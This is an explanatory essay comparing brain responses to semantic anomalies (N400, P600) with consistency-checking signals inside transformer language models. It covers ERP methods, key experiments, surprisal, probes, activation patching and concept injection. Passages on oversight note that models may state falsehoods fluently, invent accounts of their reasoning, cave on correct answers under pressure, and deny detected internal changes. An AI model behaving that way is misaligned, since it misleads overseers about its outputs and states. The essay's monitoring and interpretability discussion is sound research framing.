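# What brain responses to semantic anomalies suggest about consistency checking in language models

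## What are the N400 and the P600, and what would count as a consistency check in a model?

The N400 and the P600 are electrical responses recorded at the scalp when a person reads or hears a word that fits badly with what came before it. The N400 is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. The P600 is a positive voltage that begins at about 600 milliseconds. Researchers have recorded the N400 since 1980 and the P600 since the early 1990s, but they still disagree about what each one measures.

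The disagreement also matters for research on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models take in text piece by piece, as people do, and researchers are finding internal activity that seems to track whether a statement, an answer or the model's own output fits with what came before. But a signal that grows when something is wrong could indicate several different things, a problem brain researchers have argued over for four decades.

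### Recording a brain's response to a word

An electrode on the scalp records a constantly changing voltage, the electroencephalogram or EEG. The raw EEG reveals little about any one mental process because it mixes the activity of hundreds of neural sources. Steven Luck's *An Introduction to Event-Related Potentials and Their Neural Origins* uses a simple experiment to show how averaging can isolate the brain's response to an event. Volunteers watched a series of letters, 80 percent X and 20 percent O, and pressed one button for X and another for O. A computer marked the recording when each letter appeared. Luck's group then cut out the stretch of EEG after each marker and averaged the stretches for each letter point by point, so that the value at 24 milliseconds for X was the mean of all the voltages recorded 24 milliseconds after an X. Activity unrelated to the letter is positive on some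 trials and negative on others, so most of it cancels. The remaining waveform is the event-related potential, or ERP.

These experiments are laborious because averaging N trials reduces random background only by a factor of √N. If the background fluctuates by 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt) on a single trial, the average of 40 trials still fluctuates by about 3 microvolts, which is small enough to reveal a 9-microvolt response but not a 2-microvolt one. According to Luck, many effects need 50, 100 or even 1,000 trials per person in each condition. Researchers usually average across people as well. An ERP therefore describes how a group of readers responded to a type of sentence, and is poorly suited to showing whether one reader noticed one mistake.

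Any word on a screen evokes a brain response, since the reader has to see and recognise it. To isolate the response to the anomaly, researchers use a control sentence that makes sense but otherwise matches the anomalous sentence as closely as possible. They then subtract the control ERP from the anomalous sentence's ERP to get a "difference wave".

The bumps in an averaged curve are peaks, and researchers want to get from these to components. A component, as Brouwer and Hoeks (2013), in *A time and place for language comprehension*, use the term, reflects the neural activity behind one specific operation in one part of the brain. Nobody observes a component directly. Voltages simply add up on their way to the scalp, so an electrode records a weighted sum, as the lecture slides in ERP Info's *What is an ERP Component?* set out:

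V(t) = w₁·s₁(t) + w₂·s₂(t) + w₃·s₃(t) + …

Here each s is the activity of one source over time and each w is how strongly that source reaches the electrode. If one source contributes −5 microvolts at some moment and another contributes +4, the electrode shows −1, and an analyst could easily conclude that almost nothing happened. This partial cancelling of a negative and a positive response is called component overlap, and it can affect the N400 and P600 because they occur close together in time. Even when a component is cleanly isolated, Luck warns that its functional meaning is "virtually never" as clear as that of a button press.

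The names, at least, are simple. N or P gives the direction of the voltage, and the number gives the approximate time in milliseconds. (Many laboratories plot negative upward, so an N400 often looks like a hill.)

### Socks on bread, and the first division of labour

Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, had volunteers read 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. In two of their three experiments, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that was grammatical but made no sense, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks". Earlier work gave them reason to expect a P300, a positive wave that typically follows surprising events of all kinds. Instead, they found a negative wave that began at about 250 milliseconds and peaked at about 400.

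The size of the N400 depended on how badly the word fitted. One group read milder oddities ("He took a sip from the waterfall") and another read stronger ones ("He took a sip from the transmitter"). Raters had scored both kinds as highly unexpected, at 6.28 and 6.96 on a seven-point scale, yet the N400 was substantially larger for the stronger kind. At the electrode on the crown of the head, the difference wave for the strong anomalies reached nearly 10 microvolts, and all twelve readers showed it. Kutas and Hillyard found no significant positive wave between 600 and 900 milliseconds after these endings.

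In their third experiment, they kept the sentences sensible but printed some final words in much larger letters. Those words evoked a series of positive waves, the last at about 560 milliseconds, and no N400. So the brain processed a word with the wrong meaning differently from a word of the wrong size. They suggested that the N400 might reflect a "second look" at the word, but said they could not yet be certain which aspect of the reader's reaction it measured.

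Kutas and Hillyard (1983), in *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, put both kinds of error in prose passages. Words that made no sense in context evoked a large N400, while grammatical errors evoked smaller and less consistent responses that were distributed differently over the scalp.

A more robust response to grammar was found about a decade later. In 1992, Lee Osterhout and Phillip Holcomb reported a late positive wave, the P600. *Distinguishing Neurocognitive Processes Reflected by P600 Effects* gives "The broker persuaded to sell the stock" as an example from the first reports. "Persuaded" needs an object, but the reader sees "to" instead, and this produces the wave. Hagoort, Brown and Groothusen (1993), in *The syntactic positive shift (SPS) as an ERP measure of syntactic processing*, found a similar wave when people read Dutch sentences with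 grammatical violations. One example occurred at the verb in the Dutch equivalent of "The spoilt child throw …". They described the wave as different in kind from the known responses to meaning. Their volunteers only had to read, so it is hard to attribute the wave to the effort of judging sentences or choosing a button.

*Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies* gives an example of each response. "The cat will bake the food" evokes an N400 at "bake", and "The cat will eating the food" evokes a P600 at "eating". Brouwer and Hoeks describe this mapping, of the N400 to meaning and the P600 to grammar, as the core of many models of how the brain understands sentences. The mapping does not fully hold, because researchers later found P600s after grammatical sentences whose meaning was anomalous, a result they call the semantic P600.

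### Putting a number on expectation

"Unexpected" needs a measure. The older one is cloze probability. Researchers give people the start of a sentence, ask them to continue it, and count. If 80 out of 100 people continue "I take coffee with cream and …" with "sugar", then "sugar" has a cloze probability of 0.8 in that context. Cloze probability is one of several things that change the size of the N400, according to the review of earlier work in *Is There a Processing Preference for Object Relative Clauses in Chinese?*

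The method is weak at the low end. None of the 100 people will write "dog", and none will write "honesty", so both words score zero even if one is a good deal stranger than the other. Language models offer a finer scale, since they assign some probability to every word in their vocabulary. From that probability researchers compute surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

If a model gives "sugar" a probability of 1/2 after the coffee sentence and "dog" a probability of 1/1024, the surprisal of "sugar" is 1 bit and that of "dog" is 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Because surprisal is logarithmic, it also adds up across words. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the surprisal of the sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

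Surprisal doesn't show why a word was improbable. A rare synonym, a false statement and a grammatical error can all have a surprisal of 10 bits. Probability is also not the only property of a word that could affect the brain's response. Kutas and Hillyard (1984) named two properties in their title, *Brain potentials during reading reflect word expectancy and semantic association*. Expectancy is how likely a word is to come next given everything the context implies. Association is how closely the word is related in meaning to the words around it, whether or not it fits. In "He spread the warm bread with bakeries", the last word is strongly associated with "bread" but doesn't fit the sentence.

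### The parts of a language model that matter here

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the existing list. The running total at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream at each position.

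Most of the work inside a layer happens separately at each position. The exceptions are the attention heads, which move information between positions, and a layer has many of them. A head does two jobs, with separate sets of learned weights. The first set, which researchers call the QK (query-key) circuit, settles where the head looks. It takes the stream at the current position and the stream at each earlier position, computes a score for every pair, and scales the scores into weights that add up to 1. The second set, the OV (output-value) circuit, settles what the head copies from the places it looks at. In symbols, the output of a head at position i is

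Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

where xⱼ is the stream at position j and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the QK circuit produced. At "socks", a head might put a weight of 0.7 on "spread" and 0.2 on "bread", and bring back information about what sort of thing people spread. A later layer can then set that information against "socks", because both now sit in the same stream. The two jobs can come apart. A head may look at exactly the right word and copy something of no use for checking anything.

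Each position in a language model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the model can register that "socks" clashes with "bread" only at "socks" or later. A reader is in a similar position, which is why researchers can compare a model's activity with an ERP word by word. Unlike with an ERP, they can read every number in the model exactly from a single sentence, with no background noise to average away. They still have to infer what those numbers do, much as they do with ERP components.

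Researchers mostly use three tools to make that inference. One is a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read some property from a model's internal activity. They might record the stream at the last word of a thousand sensible sentences and a thousand senseless ones, train the probe to tell the two sets apart, and test it on sentences it has not seen. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

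Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular piece of its internal activity. The researcher runs the model on "He spread the warm bread with butter" and stores its activity, then runs it on the same sentence with "socks" in place of "butter". In a third run, the researcher uses the "socks" sentence again but replaces one piece of the activity, such as the output of a single head, with the stored piece from the "butter" run. If the model now behaves as though the sentence made sense, that piece carried information that affects the model's behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers repeat this over many pieces to try to find the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the path through the model's components that computes it.

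Concept injection leaves the text alone and alters only the inside of the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a pattern for "all caps" by recording a model's activity on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activity on a control prompt. Adding such a pattern v to the stream h at some layer, with a strength α, is a one-line operation, which *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) writes as

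h ← h + α·v

Nothing comparable exists for the N400 or the P600. ERP researchers mostly have to change the sentence and measure the response, because they cannot put the thought of bread directly into a reader's mind while keeping the text the same.

### Four meanings of "consistency check"

Saying that a model "notices" an inconsistency can mean at least four things. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", in a document that a model is reading, is enough to distinguish them.

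Suppose a text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is, forsooth, Canberra". "Forsooth" is very improbable there, so any internal activity that tracks how improbable the input is will rise sharply, which is an unexpectedness signal. The sentence contains nothing false for any other kind of check to find.

Now suppose the writer put "Sydney" as Australia's capital. People make this mistake often enough that a model trained on their writing might give "Sydney" a fairly high probability, in which case an unexpectedness signal would be fairly weak. A compatibility check, which compares a statement with stored knowledge or earlier context, would still detect the mismatch, and a model that has stored "Canberra" has the information needed for that comparison. In a novel whose first page moves the capital to Perth, the same kind of check would flag "Canberra".

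In the third case, the model reads the original sentence while an experimenter injects the concept of bread. The text is true and every word is likely. The only anomaly is that the model's activity differs from what its preceding activity would have produced. An own-state check is a computation that compares a model's output or activity with what its earlier activity would lead to, and only this kind of check could detect the injection directly.

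Own-state checks and unexpectedness signals are harder to separate when the text is the model's own output. A model computes the probability of each next word from its current activity, so high surprisal at a word in its own turn is already a mismatch between what it was about to write and what the text contains. They can be separated by holding the text fixed and changing the earlier activity. Lindsey did something like this with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as though the model had written it. The prefill was the out-of-place word "bread", and when asked about it afterwards, the model described it as an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the prefill, the model described the same word as intended. The injection probably also made "bread" a more likely next word, so lower surprisal may have contributed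 to the change. Still, the result shows that the model's answer depended on its earlier activity and not on the text alone.

The last of the four is the error report, an explicit statement that something is wrong. A model can produce one without checking anything. If a user replies "Are you sure?", a model may apologise for a correct "Canberra" because it has been trained into a habit of giving way. A model can also detect a change without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of an open model, Qwen-32B, which by default denied that anything had happened. When they decoded the residual stream at the middle layers as though it were the model's final output, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers.

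### Why overseers would want such a signal

People who oversee AI systems mostly have to rely on the text the models produce. This is weak evidence, because a model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and its accounts of its own reasoning may be invented. People also use these systems too much for anyone to check every answer by hand. An internal signal would provide evidence even if the model did not, or could not, report a problem. ERPs appealed to psychologists for a similar reason. Luck lists among the technique's greatest advantages its ability to track a person's processing covertly, without requiring a response. A compatibility check that an overseer could read might flag a wrong answer before anyone acted on it, and an own-state check might detect words that someone else had inserted into the model's output. Apart from whether such a signal would be reliable enough, it has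 to track the right property. A monitor meant to catch false answers but based on unexpectedness would flag an unusual but harmless word such as "forsooth" and miss a predictable but false one such as "Sydney".

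## Do people detect semantic anomalies by one process or several?

People probably detect semantic anomalies by at least two processes. Some sentences enlarge the P600 without changing the N400, and others enlarge the N400 without changing the P600. Researchers call each result a dissociation, and these results make it likely that the two responses reflect separate processes. The evidence is not clear-cut, however, because some anomalies that should evoke both responses seem to evoke only one, and it is hard to tell whether the other is absent or hidden.

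### Meals and tabletops

"The hearty meal was devouring the kids" is grammatical but absurd. If the N400 responded to meaning and the P600 to grammar, "devouring" should evoke an N400. Kim and Osterhout (2005) tested this prediction in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*. Twenty-four students read sentences at one word every 700 milliseconds, then pressed a button to judge whether each sentence was normal. Each student saw 32 such absurd sentences, mixed with passive controls ("The hearty meal was devoured by the kids"), active controls ("The hungry boy was devouring the cookies") and about a hundred fillers. The verbs in the absurd sentences evoked a P600 that began at about 550 milliseconds, but their N400 did not differ reliably from the N400 in either control.

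Kim and Osterhout ran a second experiment, with 29 other students, to rule out the possibility that readers who saw "The hearty meal was …" already expected a passive verb, because meals are inanimate, and took the "-ing" for a grammatical slip. They swapped the beginnings of their absurd sentences. For example, they used the beginning of "The dusty tabletops were wiping" to make "The dusty tabletops were devouring". If an inanimate subject were enough to cause the P600, it should have appeared here too. Instead, the verb evoked an N400 and no P600, while the original meal sentences again evoked a P600 and no N400.

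The students accepted only 3 percent of the meal sentences and 6 percent of the tabletop sentences as normal. Their button presses alone would suggest that they handled both kinds the same way.

Kim and Osterhout proposed that the sensible reading, in which someone devours the meal, is so attractive that readers adopt it against the grammar and then find that the verb has the wrong ending. On their account, nothing sensible connects tabletops with devouring, so readers follow the grammar and run into a problem of meaning. But *Prediction as memory retrieval* (Chow, Momma and colleagues, 2016) cites later studies that found P600s in sentences with no such attractive reading. A simpler explanation of the N400 result could be that "meal" is closely associated with "devour" and "tabletop" isn't. That doesn't explain why the tabletop sentences produced no P600, though, since devouring tabletops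 make no more sense than devouring meals.

### Reversing who did what to whom

Researchers can also create an anomaly by reversing the roles in an event, which barely changes the important words. Hoeks, Stowe and Doedens, in *Seeing Words in Context* (2004), used Dutch, where the verb can come last. Their volunteers read the equivalent of "The javelin was by the athletes thrown", which is normal in Dutch, or "The javelin has the athletes thrown", in which the javelin does the throwing. The N400 at "thrown" was the same in both, but the P600 was much larger in the absurd version.

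Other sentences ended in a word unrelated to javelins or athletes, such as "summarized", which evoked a substantial N400 after either beginning. The N400 was larger after "The javelin was by the athletes", which creates a strong expectation of "thrown", than after the other beginning, which doesn't. Association could explain the earlier results but not this difference, because both sentences were equally anomalous and shared the same nouns. The N400 must therefore depend on more than how closely the words are related.

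Chow and colleagues, reviewing experiments by their own group and others, describe a similar result in Mandarin. The particle *ba* lets both nouns come before the verb, so "cop *ba* thief arrest" means the cop arrested the thief, and "thief *ba* cop arrest" means the reverse. People asked to continue the sentence are much more likely to supply "arrest" after "cop *ba* thief" than after "thief *ba* cop". Yet the N400 at the verb was the same in both versions, and only the P600 was larger for the reversed one.

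They then compared reversing the nouns with replacing one of them. In English, changing "which customer the waitress had served" to "which waitress the customer had served" lowered the cloze probability of the verb but had no effect on the N400. Changing "which tenant the landlord had evicted" to "which realtor the landlord had evicted" lowered it by about as much, but increased the N400. The N400 also grew when the replaced noun was still in the sentence but in a different position. It differed at "evicted" between "The exterminator inquired which neighbor the landlord had evicted" and "The neighbor inquired which exterminator the landlord had evicted". These sentences contain the same words, so readers can't simply have been relating "evicted" to every word they had seen.

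Chow and colleagues argue from this that readers first work out which nouns belong with the coming verb, and use those nouns to predict it before they can use who is doing what to whom. If so, the N400 should become sensitive to a reversal when readers have a little more time. In Mandarin, they moved the phrase "yesterday afternoon" from the start of the sentence to just before the verb, and reversed sentences then evoked a larger N400. The effect appeared only where the reversal strongly affected how likely people were to supply the verb. In two-word Japanese sentences, a particle marked a bee as either stinging or stung, and the N400 became sensitive to such reversals when the interval between word onsets rose from 800 to 1,200 milliseconds.

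A missing N400 therefore doesn't show that the brain can't use a piece of information. The information may have arrived too late to affect that response, and the P600 in the faster sentences suggests that readers did use it soon afterwards.

The German evidence is less clear. German can mark a noun's role on the word before it, so readers know early who is doing what. In *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions*, Stone and Rabovsky (2025) had 74 German speakers read sentences such as "The viewers want to know which guest the moderator invited", and reversed the roles by changing only the case endings. The verb came either without delay, after a neutral phrase ("additionally") or after a phrase that suited the usual event ("to the panel show"). Reversed sentences evoked a larger N400 overall, though only by about 0.45 microvolts. Stone and Rabovsky conclude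 that the neutral phrase helped readers notice the reversal and that the related phrase helped less. But in their main statistical model, the effect of reversal did not change reliably across the three conditions. The estimated change from no delay to the neutral phrase was 0.05 microvolts, with a 95 percent interval from an increase of 0.39 to a decrease of 0.30, which is weak support for an effect of delay. The study was also planned around the N400, so it provides little evidence about the P600.

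German sentences tested earlier, in which switches operated technicians, also evoked a larger N400 than the sensible version. The effect of role reversal thus varies with language and timing, and role reversals do not always evoke only a P600.

### A menu after leaving the restaurant

In most of these sentences, a reader could restore sense by changing a verb ending or exchanging two nouns. A P600 might then reflect an attempt at repair. Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker, in *Event-related potentials index lexical retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) during language comprehension* (2019), removed this possibility by putting the anomaly in the story. Their German volunteers read one of three opening sentences:

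- John entered the restaurant.
- John left the restaurant.
- John entered the apartment.

Each opening continued with "Before long, he opened the menu". The final sentence is grammatical and makes sense on its own, and no change to its grammar would make it fit the second or third opening.

Across all 90 stories, raters scored word pairs such as "restaurant" and "menu" as closely related, with an average of 6.32 on a seven-point scale, while pairs such as "apartment" and "menu" averaged 1.56. Plausibility averaged 6.28 in stories like the one about entering the restaurant, 2.42 in those like the one about leaving it, and 1.93 in those like the one about entering the apartment. Stories like the one about leaving therefore combined strong association with poor plausibility.

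The average voltage at the midline scalp electrodes between 300 and 500 milliseconds was 1.12 microvolts for the first story, 1.17 for the second and −1.91 for the third. An implausible menu had no effect on the N400 if the story included a restaurant. Expectancy doesn't explain this, because people supplied the target word less often after the story about leaving the restaurant (13 percent) than after the one about entering it (38 percent).

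The P600 results were less decisive. The word "menu" evoked this late positive wave in stories about leaving the restaurant, but the effect was reliable mainly between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds. Delogu and colleagues suggest that readers need longer to compare a word with the whole story than with its own sentence. The wave also seemed to depend on noticing the problem. Volunteers judged every story, and they accepted 32 percent of the ones about leaving. The ten most accurate judges showed a reliable P600 and the ten least accurate did not, but with groups this small the difference is suggestive at most.

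Readers found the apartment story the least plausible and rejected it most often, yet at the usual electrodes it evoked a large N400 and no P600. None of the theories under test had predicted this, and the sentence about devouring tabletops poses the same puzzle.

### When one response hides another

Delogu and colleagues proposed that component overlap had hidden the P600. Suppose two anomalies each add 2 microvolts of P600 at 700 milliseconds. The first evoked a small N400 that has faded to −0.5 microvolts by then, so the electrode records +1.5 and the researcher reports a P600. The second evoked a large N400 that still contributes −2, so the electrode records 0 and the researcher reports no P600, even though the underlying P600 was the same size.

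They had some evidence for this in their own recordings. In the apartment story, the negative wave lasted well into the P600 period, especially towards the front of the head. At the very back of the head, the response to "menu" was significantly more positive in the apartment story than in the sensible one, and about as positive as in the story about leaving. But they looked there after the expected P600 had failed to appear, so the finding needed to be tested in a new experiment.

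Overlap between the N400 and the P600 could explain a much wider disagreement. *On the Proper Treatment of the N400 and P600 in Language Comprehension* (Brouwer and Crocker, 2017) discusses a review by Van Petten and Luka of 64 comparisons between senseless and sensible sentence endings, from 45 studies. The studies were alike in most respects, yet 21 comparisons showed an N400 followed by a P600 and 43 showed only an N400. It would be odd if the same kind of anomaly set off an extra process in only a third of the comparisons. Brouwer and Crocker argue that the P600 was present throughout, and that whether it was visible depended on its size relative to the N400.

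The reader's task affects the balance between the N400 and the P600. Brouwer and Crocker describe two experiments by Kolk and colleagues in which senseless words evoked both responses when people judged each sentence, but only an N400 when they didn't. The P600 to role reversals, which had no large N400 to compete with, appeared in both experiments. Brouwer and Crocker note that the studies in the review had no judgement task, which would have kept their P600s small.

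The explanation that a P600 was present but hidden can account for almost any missing P600, so it is hard to refute unless researchers can estimate the hidden response separately. To address this, they can use regression or compare anomalies whose N400s are equal, so that subtracting one curve from the other cancels the N400s.

### Estimating a hidden P600

Instead of averaging the trials in each condition, a regression-based ERP analysis keeps them separate and asks how much of the voltage each property of the word predicts. For every reader, electrode and 2-millisecond slice of time, the researcher fits an equation such as

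Y = β₀ + β₁ · unrelatedness + β₂ · implausibility + ε

Here Y is the voltage on one trial, the two scores come from people who rated the materials beforehand, and ε is the part of the voltage the equation doesn't predict. The researcher rescales each score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fits the equation separately at each time slice. This gives one curve for β₁ and another for β₂. Each curve shows how much the voltage changes with one property at each point in time when the other property is held fixed.

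Suppose that at 700 milliseconds β₁ is −1 microvolt and β₂ is +1. Replacing a related, plausible word with an unrelated, implausible one might raise both scores by 2. The predicted voltage then changes by −2 + 2 = 0, so the averaged curves meet and the P600 seems absent. The regression can still recover a β₂ of +1 because other trials differ in plausibility but not in relatedness.

This requires materials in which relatedness and plausibility vary separately. The 2019 experiment had no story with an unrelated but plausible word, so it could not show whether implausibility adds the same amount to the voltage for related and unrelated words. Delogu, Aurnhammer and colleagues (2025), in *On the biphasic nature of the N400-P600 complex underlying language comprehension*, added this condition by using a second target word. In the stories, Markus either sits down in a restaurant or leaves it, and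 soon opens either the menu or the house door. Opening the house door is strange while he is sitting in the restaurant but normal after he has left.

| Opening sentence | Word | Relatedness (1–7) | Plausibility (1–7) | Cloze probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat down in the restaurant | menu | 6.52 | 6.38 | 0.50 |
| Left the restaurant | menu | 6.52 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| Left the restaurant | house door | 1.70 | 5.03 | 0.004 |
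| Sat down in the restaurant | house door | 1.70 | 2.14 | 0.00 |

The figures are averages over 100 such stories. Delogu and colleagues also replaced the task of judging every story with unpredictable comprehension questions after about a third of them, so the 28 readers in the analysis had to attend to everything.

Unrelated words evoked a larger N400, averaging −0.98 microvolts compared with 1.23 for related words, and plausibility had no reliable effect on it. Between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, implausible words evoked a more positive voltage than plausible ones, at 2.96 microvolts compared with 1.81. The regression results were similar: unrelatedness lowered the early voltage and implausibility raised the later voltage. This is the clearest dissociation of the set because each property varied while the other stayed roughly constant.

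The critical comparison was between opening the house door and opening the menu in the restaurant, because the equivalent pair in 2019 had produced an N400 and nothing visible after it. This time, the house door evoked an N400 and then a P600 at the back of the head. An unrelated, implausible word can therefore evoke both responses, as the overlap explanation requires.

The regression with only separate effects of relatedness and implausibility underestimated the late positive wave, the P600, for unrelated words. The fit improved when Delogu and colleagues let the two effects interact, and it improved about as much when they instead added the cloze probability of the related word, "menu". Half of the people who completed the restaurant story supplied "menu", so a house door there was implausible and also violated a strong expectation. The P600 may therefore reflect violated expectations as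 well as implausibility.

Regression still doesn't isolate a component. β₂ reflects the part of the voltage that varies with people's plausibility ratings, and several sources in the brain could contribute to it. Brouwer and Crocker say that techniques of this kind offer complementary evidence but cannot undo the mixing of signals at the scalp. The equations also explained at most about 0.5% of the variation in voltage on individual trials at the electrodes reported.

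### Did the task make the difference?

Delogu and colleagues attribute the reappearance of the P600 mainly to the comprehension questions. They argue that people who might be asked about any detail have to understand the whole text, while people who only judge plausibility can read more narrowly. Deeper reading would enlarge the P600 enough for it to remain visible despite the overlap.

This is plausible, but they did not vary the task within the experiment. They compared their results with earlier studies that used other volunteers and somewhat different sentences. The explanation also seems to conflict with Brouwer and Crocker's 2017 prediction that judging each sentence would make the P600 visible for all semantic anomalies. In 2019 volunteers judged every story, but the P600 for the apartment story still did not appear at the usual electrodes. The explanation and the prediction are compatible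 if judging produces a larger P600 than having no task, and comprehension questions produce a larger one still. Testing this would require giving the same sentences to readers under all three conditions.

The severity of the anomaly probably matters as well. Delogu and colleagues cite several experiments, including one from 2021 by Christoph Aurnhammer's group, in which flagrant violations evoked both an N400 and a P600 even though people were judging plausibility. They also cite the 2021 experiment as evidence that expectancy affects the N400 alongside association. In 2023 Aurnhammer's group tested the overlap explanation another way, by priming the target word to shrink the N400, and again found that the P600 depended on plausibility. These results support the overlap explanation in general, but it doesn't easily account for the devouring tabletops, because Kim and Osterhout's students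 judged every sentence and the violation was flagrant.

### A third response

Both the N400 and the P600 can follow a word that makes no sense. In *A Tale of Two Positivities and the N400* (2020), Kuperberg, Brothers and Wlotko used three-sentence stories to separate words that make no sense from words that are sensible but unexpected. In one story, lifeguards hear of sharks near the beach and want to prevent any incidents. The story continues, "Hence, they cautioned the …", and most people expect "swimmers". The 39 readers saw either "swimmers", the unexpected but sensible "trainees", or the impossible "drawer". "Trainees" and "drawer" also appeared in a vaguer story about two men who have received some news, which did not lead readers to strongly expect any particular word.

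All the unexpected words evoked a larger N400 than "swimmers" did. "Drawer" then evoked a P600 at the back of the head in both stories. "Trainees" evoked a different positive wave, strongest at the front of the head, but only in the lifeguard story, where it replaced a strongly expected word. Kuperberg and colleagues connect this late frontal positivity with successfully revising one's picture of the situation, and the P600 with an initial failure to do so. Even if that interpretation is wrong, the three responses differ in location and in which words evoke them, which suggests at least three processes.

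This also weakens one argument for overlap. Brouwer and Crocker note that unexpected but sensible endings showed a late positive wave in 18 of 27 comparisons, twice the rate for senseless endings. They attribute this to smaller N400s, which hid less of the P600. But some of those waves may have been the frontal response rather than a P600 made visible by a smaller N400.

Kuperberg and colleagues also found that the N400 was slightly larger for "drawer" than for "trainees", even though they had matched the two words for expectancy and relatedness to the story. Delogu and colleagues found no such effect of plausibility in 2019 or 2025. The studies used different kinds of anomaly, since nobody can caution a drawer, whereas someone could conceivably open a menu after leaving a restaurant. It would be safer to say that plausibility has little effect on the N400, rather than none, once association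 is controlled.

### Separate processes that may still interact

In the lifeguard story, "drawer" was neither the expected word nor something one can caution. Kuperberg and colleagues designed this condition to test whether the frontal response and the P600 came from independent processes. If they did, their effects should add, and "drawer" should have evoked both. It evoked only the P600, which was larger than the one it evoked in the vaguer story, so the strength of the reader's expectation mattered even without the frontal response. Together, these results suggest that the processes affect each other. One possibility is that readers cannot revise their picture of the situation until they have found some way to make sense of the word.

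The relation between the N400 and the P600 is harder to settle. The menu experiments show that plausibility can change the later response while the earlier one stays the same. This is consistent with two independent processes, but also with the first feeding the second. A reader may retrieve the meaning of "menu" equally easily in both restaurant stories, then have more trouble fitting that meaning into one of them. Most theories of the two responses assume some such connection, though they disagree about what each stage does.

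Averaging makes the question even harder to answer. When the average for a condition shows an N400 followed by a P600, each anomalous word may have produced both responses, or some trials or readers may have produced mainly an N400 and others mainly a P600. To show that one stage feeds into the other, researchers would need to find that the size or timing of the N400 on a given trial predicts the P600 on that trial, beyond what the word's relatedness and plausibility predict.

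## What do the N400 and the P600 each index?

The size of each response depends on how difficult some mental operation is or how much of it occurs, but researchers have not settled which operation that is for either response. Most current accounts connect the N400 with how well the context has prepared the reader for a word's meaning, but they disagree about whether it also reflects the work of fitting that meaning into the sentence. Researchers disagree more sharply about the P600. Some think it reflects ordinary interpretation, which takes more effort when a sentence is strange, while others think it reflects a check that starts only when something seems wrong.

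### Retrieval, then integration

Harm Brouwer, John Hoeks and Matthew Crocker defend the simplest account of both responses, which they call Retrieval-Integration. As Brouwer and Hoeks describe it, the N400 reflects how easily a reader retrieves what they know about a word from long-term memory. Retrieval is easier if the context has already activated some of that knowledge. "Spread" and "bread" activate a lot of what people know about butter and little of what they know about socks, so "socks" evokes a larger N400 than "butter" does. The P600 reflects the effort of working the retrieved meaning into a mental picture of what the writer is communicating. Every word goes through both steps and so contributes to both responses.

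This explains the Dutch javelin sentences. The words "javelin" and "athletes" bring throwing to mind equally well in "The javelin has the athletes thrown" and in the normal version, so the N400 is the same for both. Only the absurd version describes something that makes no sense, and the reader may wonder whether they misunderstood, whether the sentence is ironic, or whether the story really involves a living javelin. Brouwer and Hoeks attribute the larger P600 to this effort to recover a meaning.

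Brouwer, Crocker and colleagues (2017), in *A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing*, extend the idea to grammar. "The spoilt child throw" leaves the reader unsure whether the speaker meant one child or several, which makes the picture harder to build. They also turned the account into a small neural network. It takes in a sentence one word at a time and passes each word along a chain:

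word form → retrieval layer → word meaning → integration layer → who did what to whom

The network represents each word's meaning as 100 numbers derived from Dutch newspaper text. Its final output has 300 numbers, 100 each for the one acting, the action and the thing acted on. Before each new word, the network copies the current state of the integration layer and feeds it back into both the retrieval layer and the integration layer, so the context affects both retrieval and integration.

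Brouwer and colleagues first trained the integration part to turn word meanings into an interpretation. They then froze it, added the retrieval layer and trained the whole network again. The 16,000 training sentences used 20 nouns and 10 verbs. Half covered every possible combination, so that the network could represent absurd events, and half repeated a few typical ones, such as a cook preparing a meal. The training used no brain data. Afterwards, they estimated the two responses to each word as

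N400 = 1 − cos(retrieval layer now, retrieval layer one word earlier)

P600 = 1 − cos(integration layer now, integration layer one word earlier)

The cosine between two patterns of activity is 1 when they have the same proportions and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The N400 estimate for a word is 1 minus the cosine between the retrieval layer's states before and after that word, so a cosine of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.7.

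They tested two separately trained versions of the network, each on ten sentences per type. Reversing the roles increased the P600 estimate but had no reliable effect on the N400 estimate. Replacing the verb with an unrelated one, as in "The javelin has the athletes summarized", increased both estimates. Hoeks's group had found the same pattern in Dutch readers.

The network's internal activity shows where the pattern came from. After "prepared" in "The meal has the cook prepared" and "The meal was by the cook prepared", the two retrieval patterns had a cosine of 0.85, while the integration patterns had a cosine of 0.57. Replacing "prepared" with "sung" in the second sentence lowered the cosine between the retrieval patterns to 0.27.

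However, the network's P600 estimates were largest for the unrelated verbs, whereas the Dutch readers' P600s were largest for the reversed roles. When Brouwer and colleagues subtracted each condition's N400 from its P600 in the readers' data, the anomalous sentences fell in the same order as in the network. This fits the idea that a large N400 hides part of the P600, but they made the correction after seeing the mismatch. The network can't produce this overlap between the N400 and the P600 because it always finishes retrieval before it starts integration, an order they say is "almost certainly wrong" for the brain.

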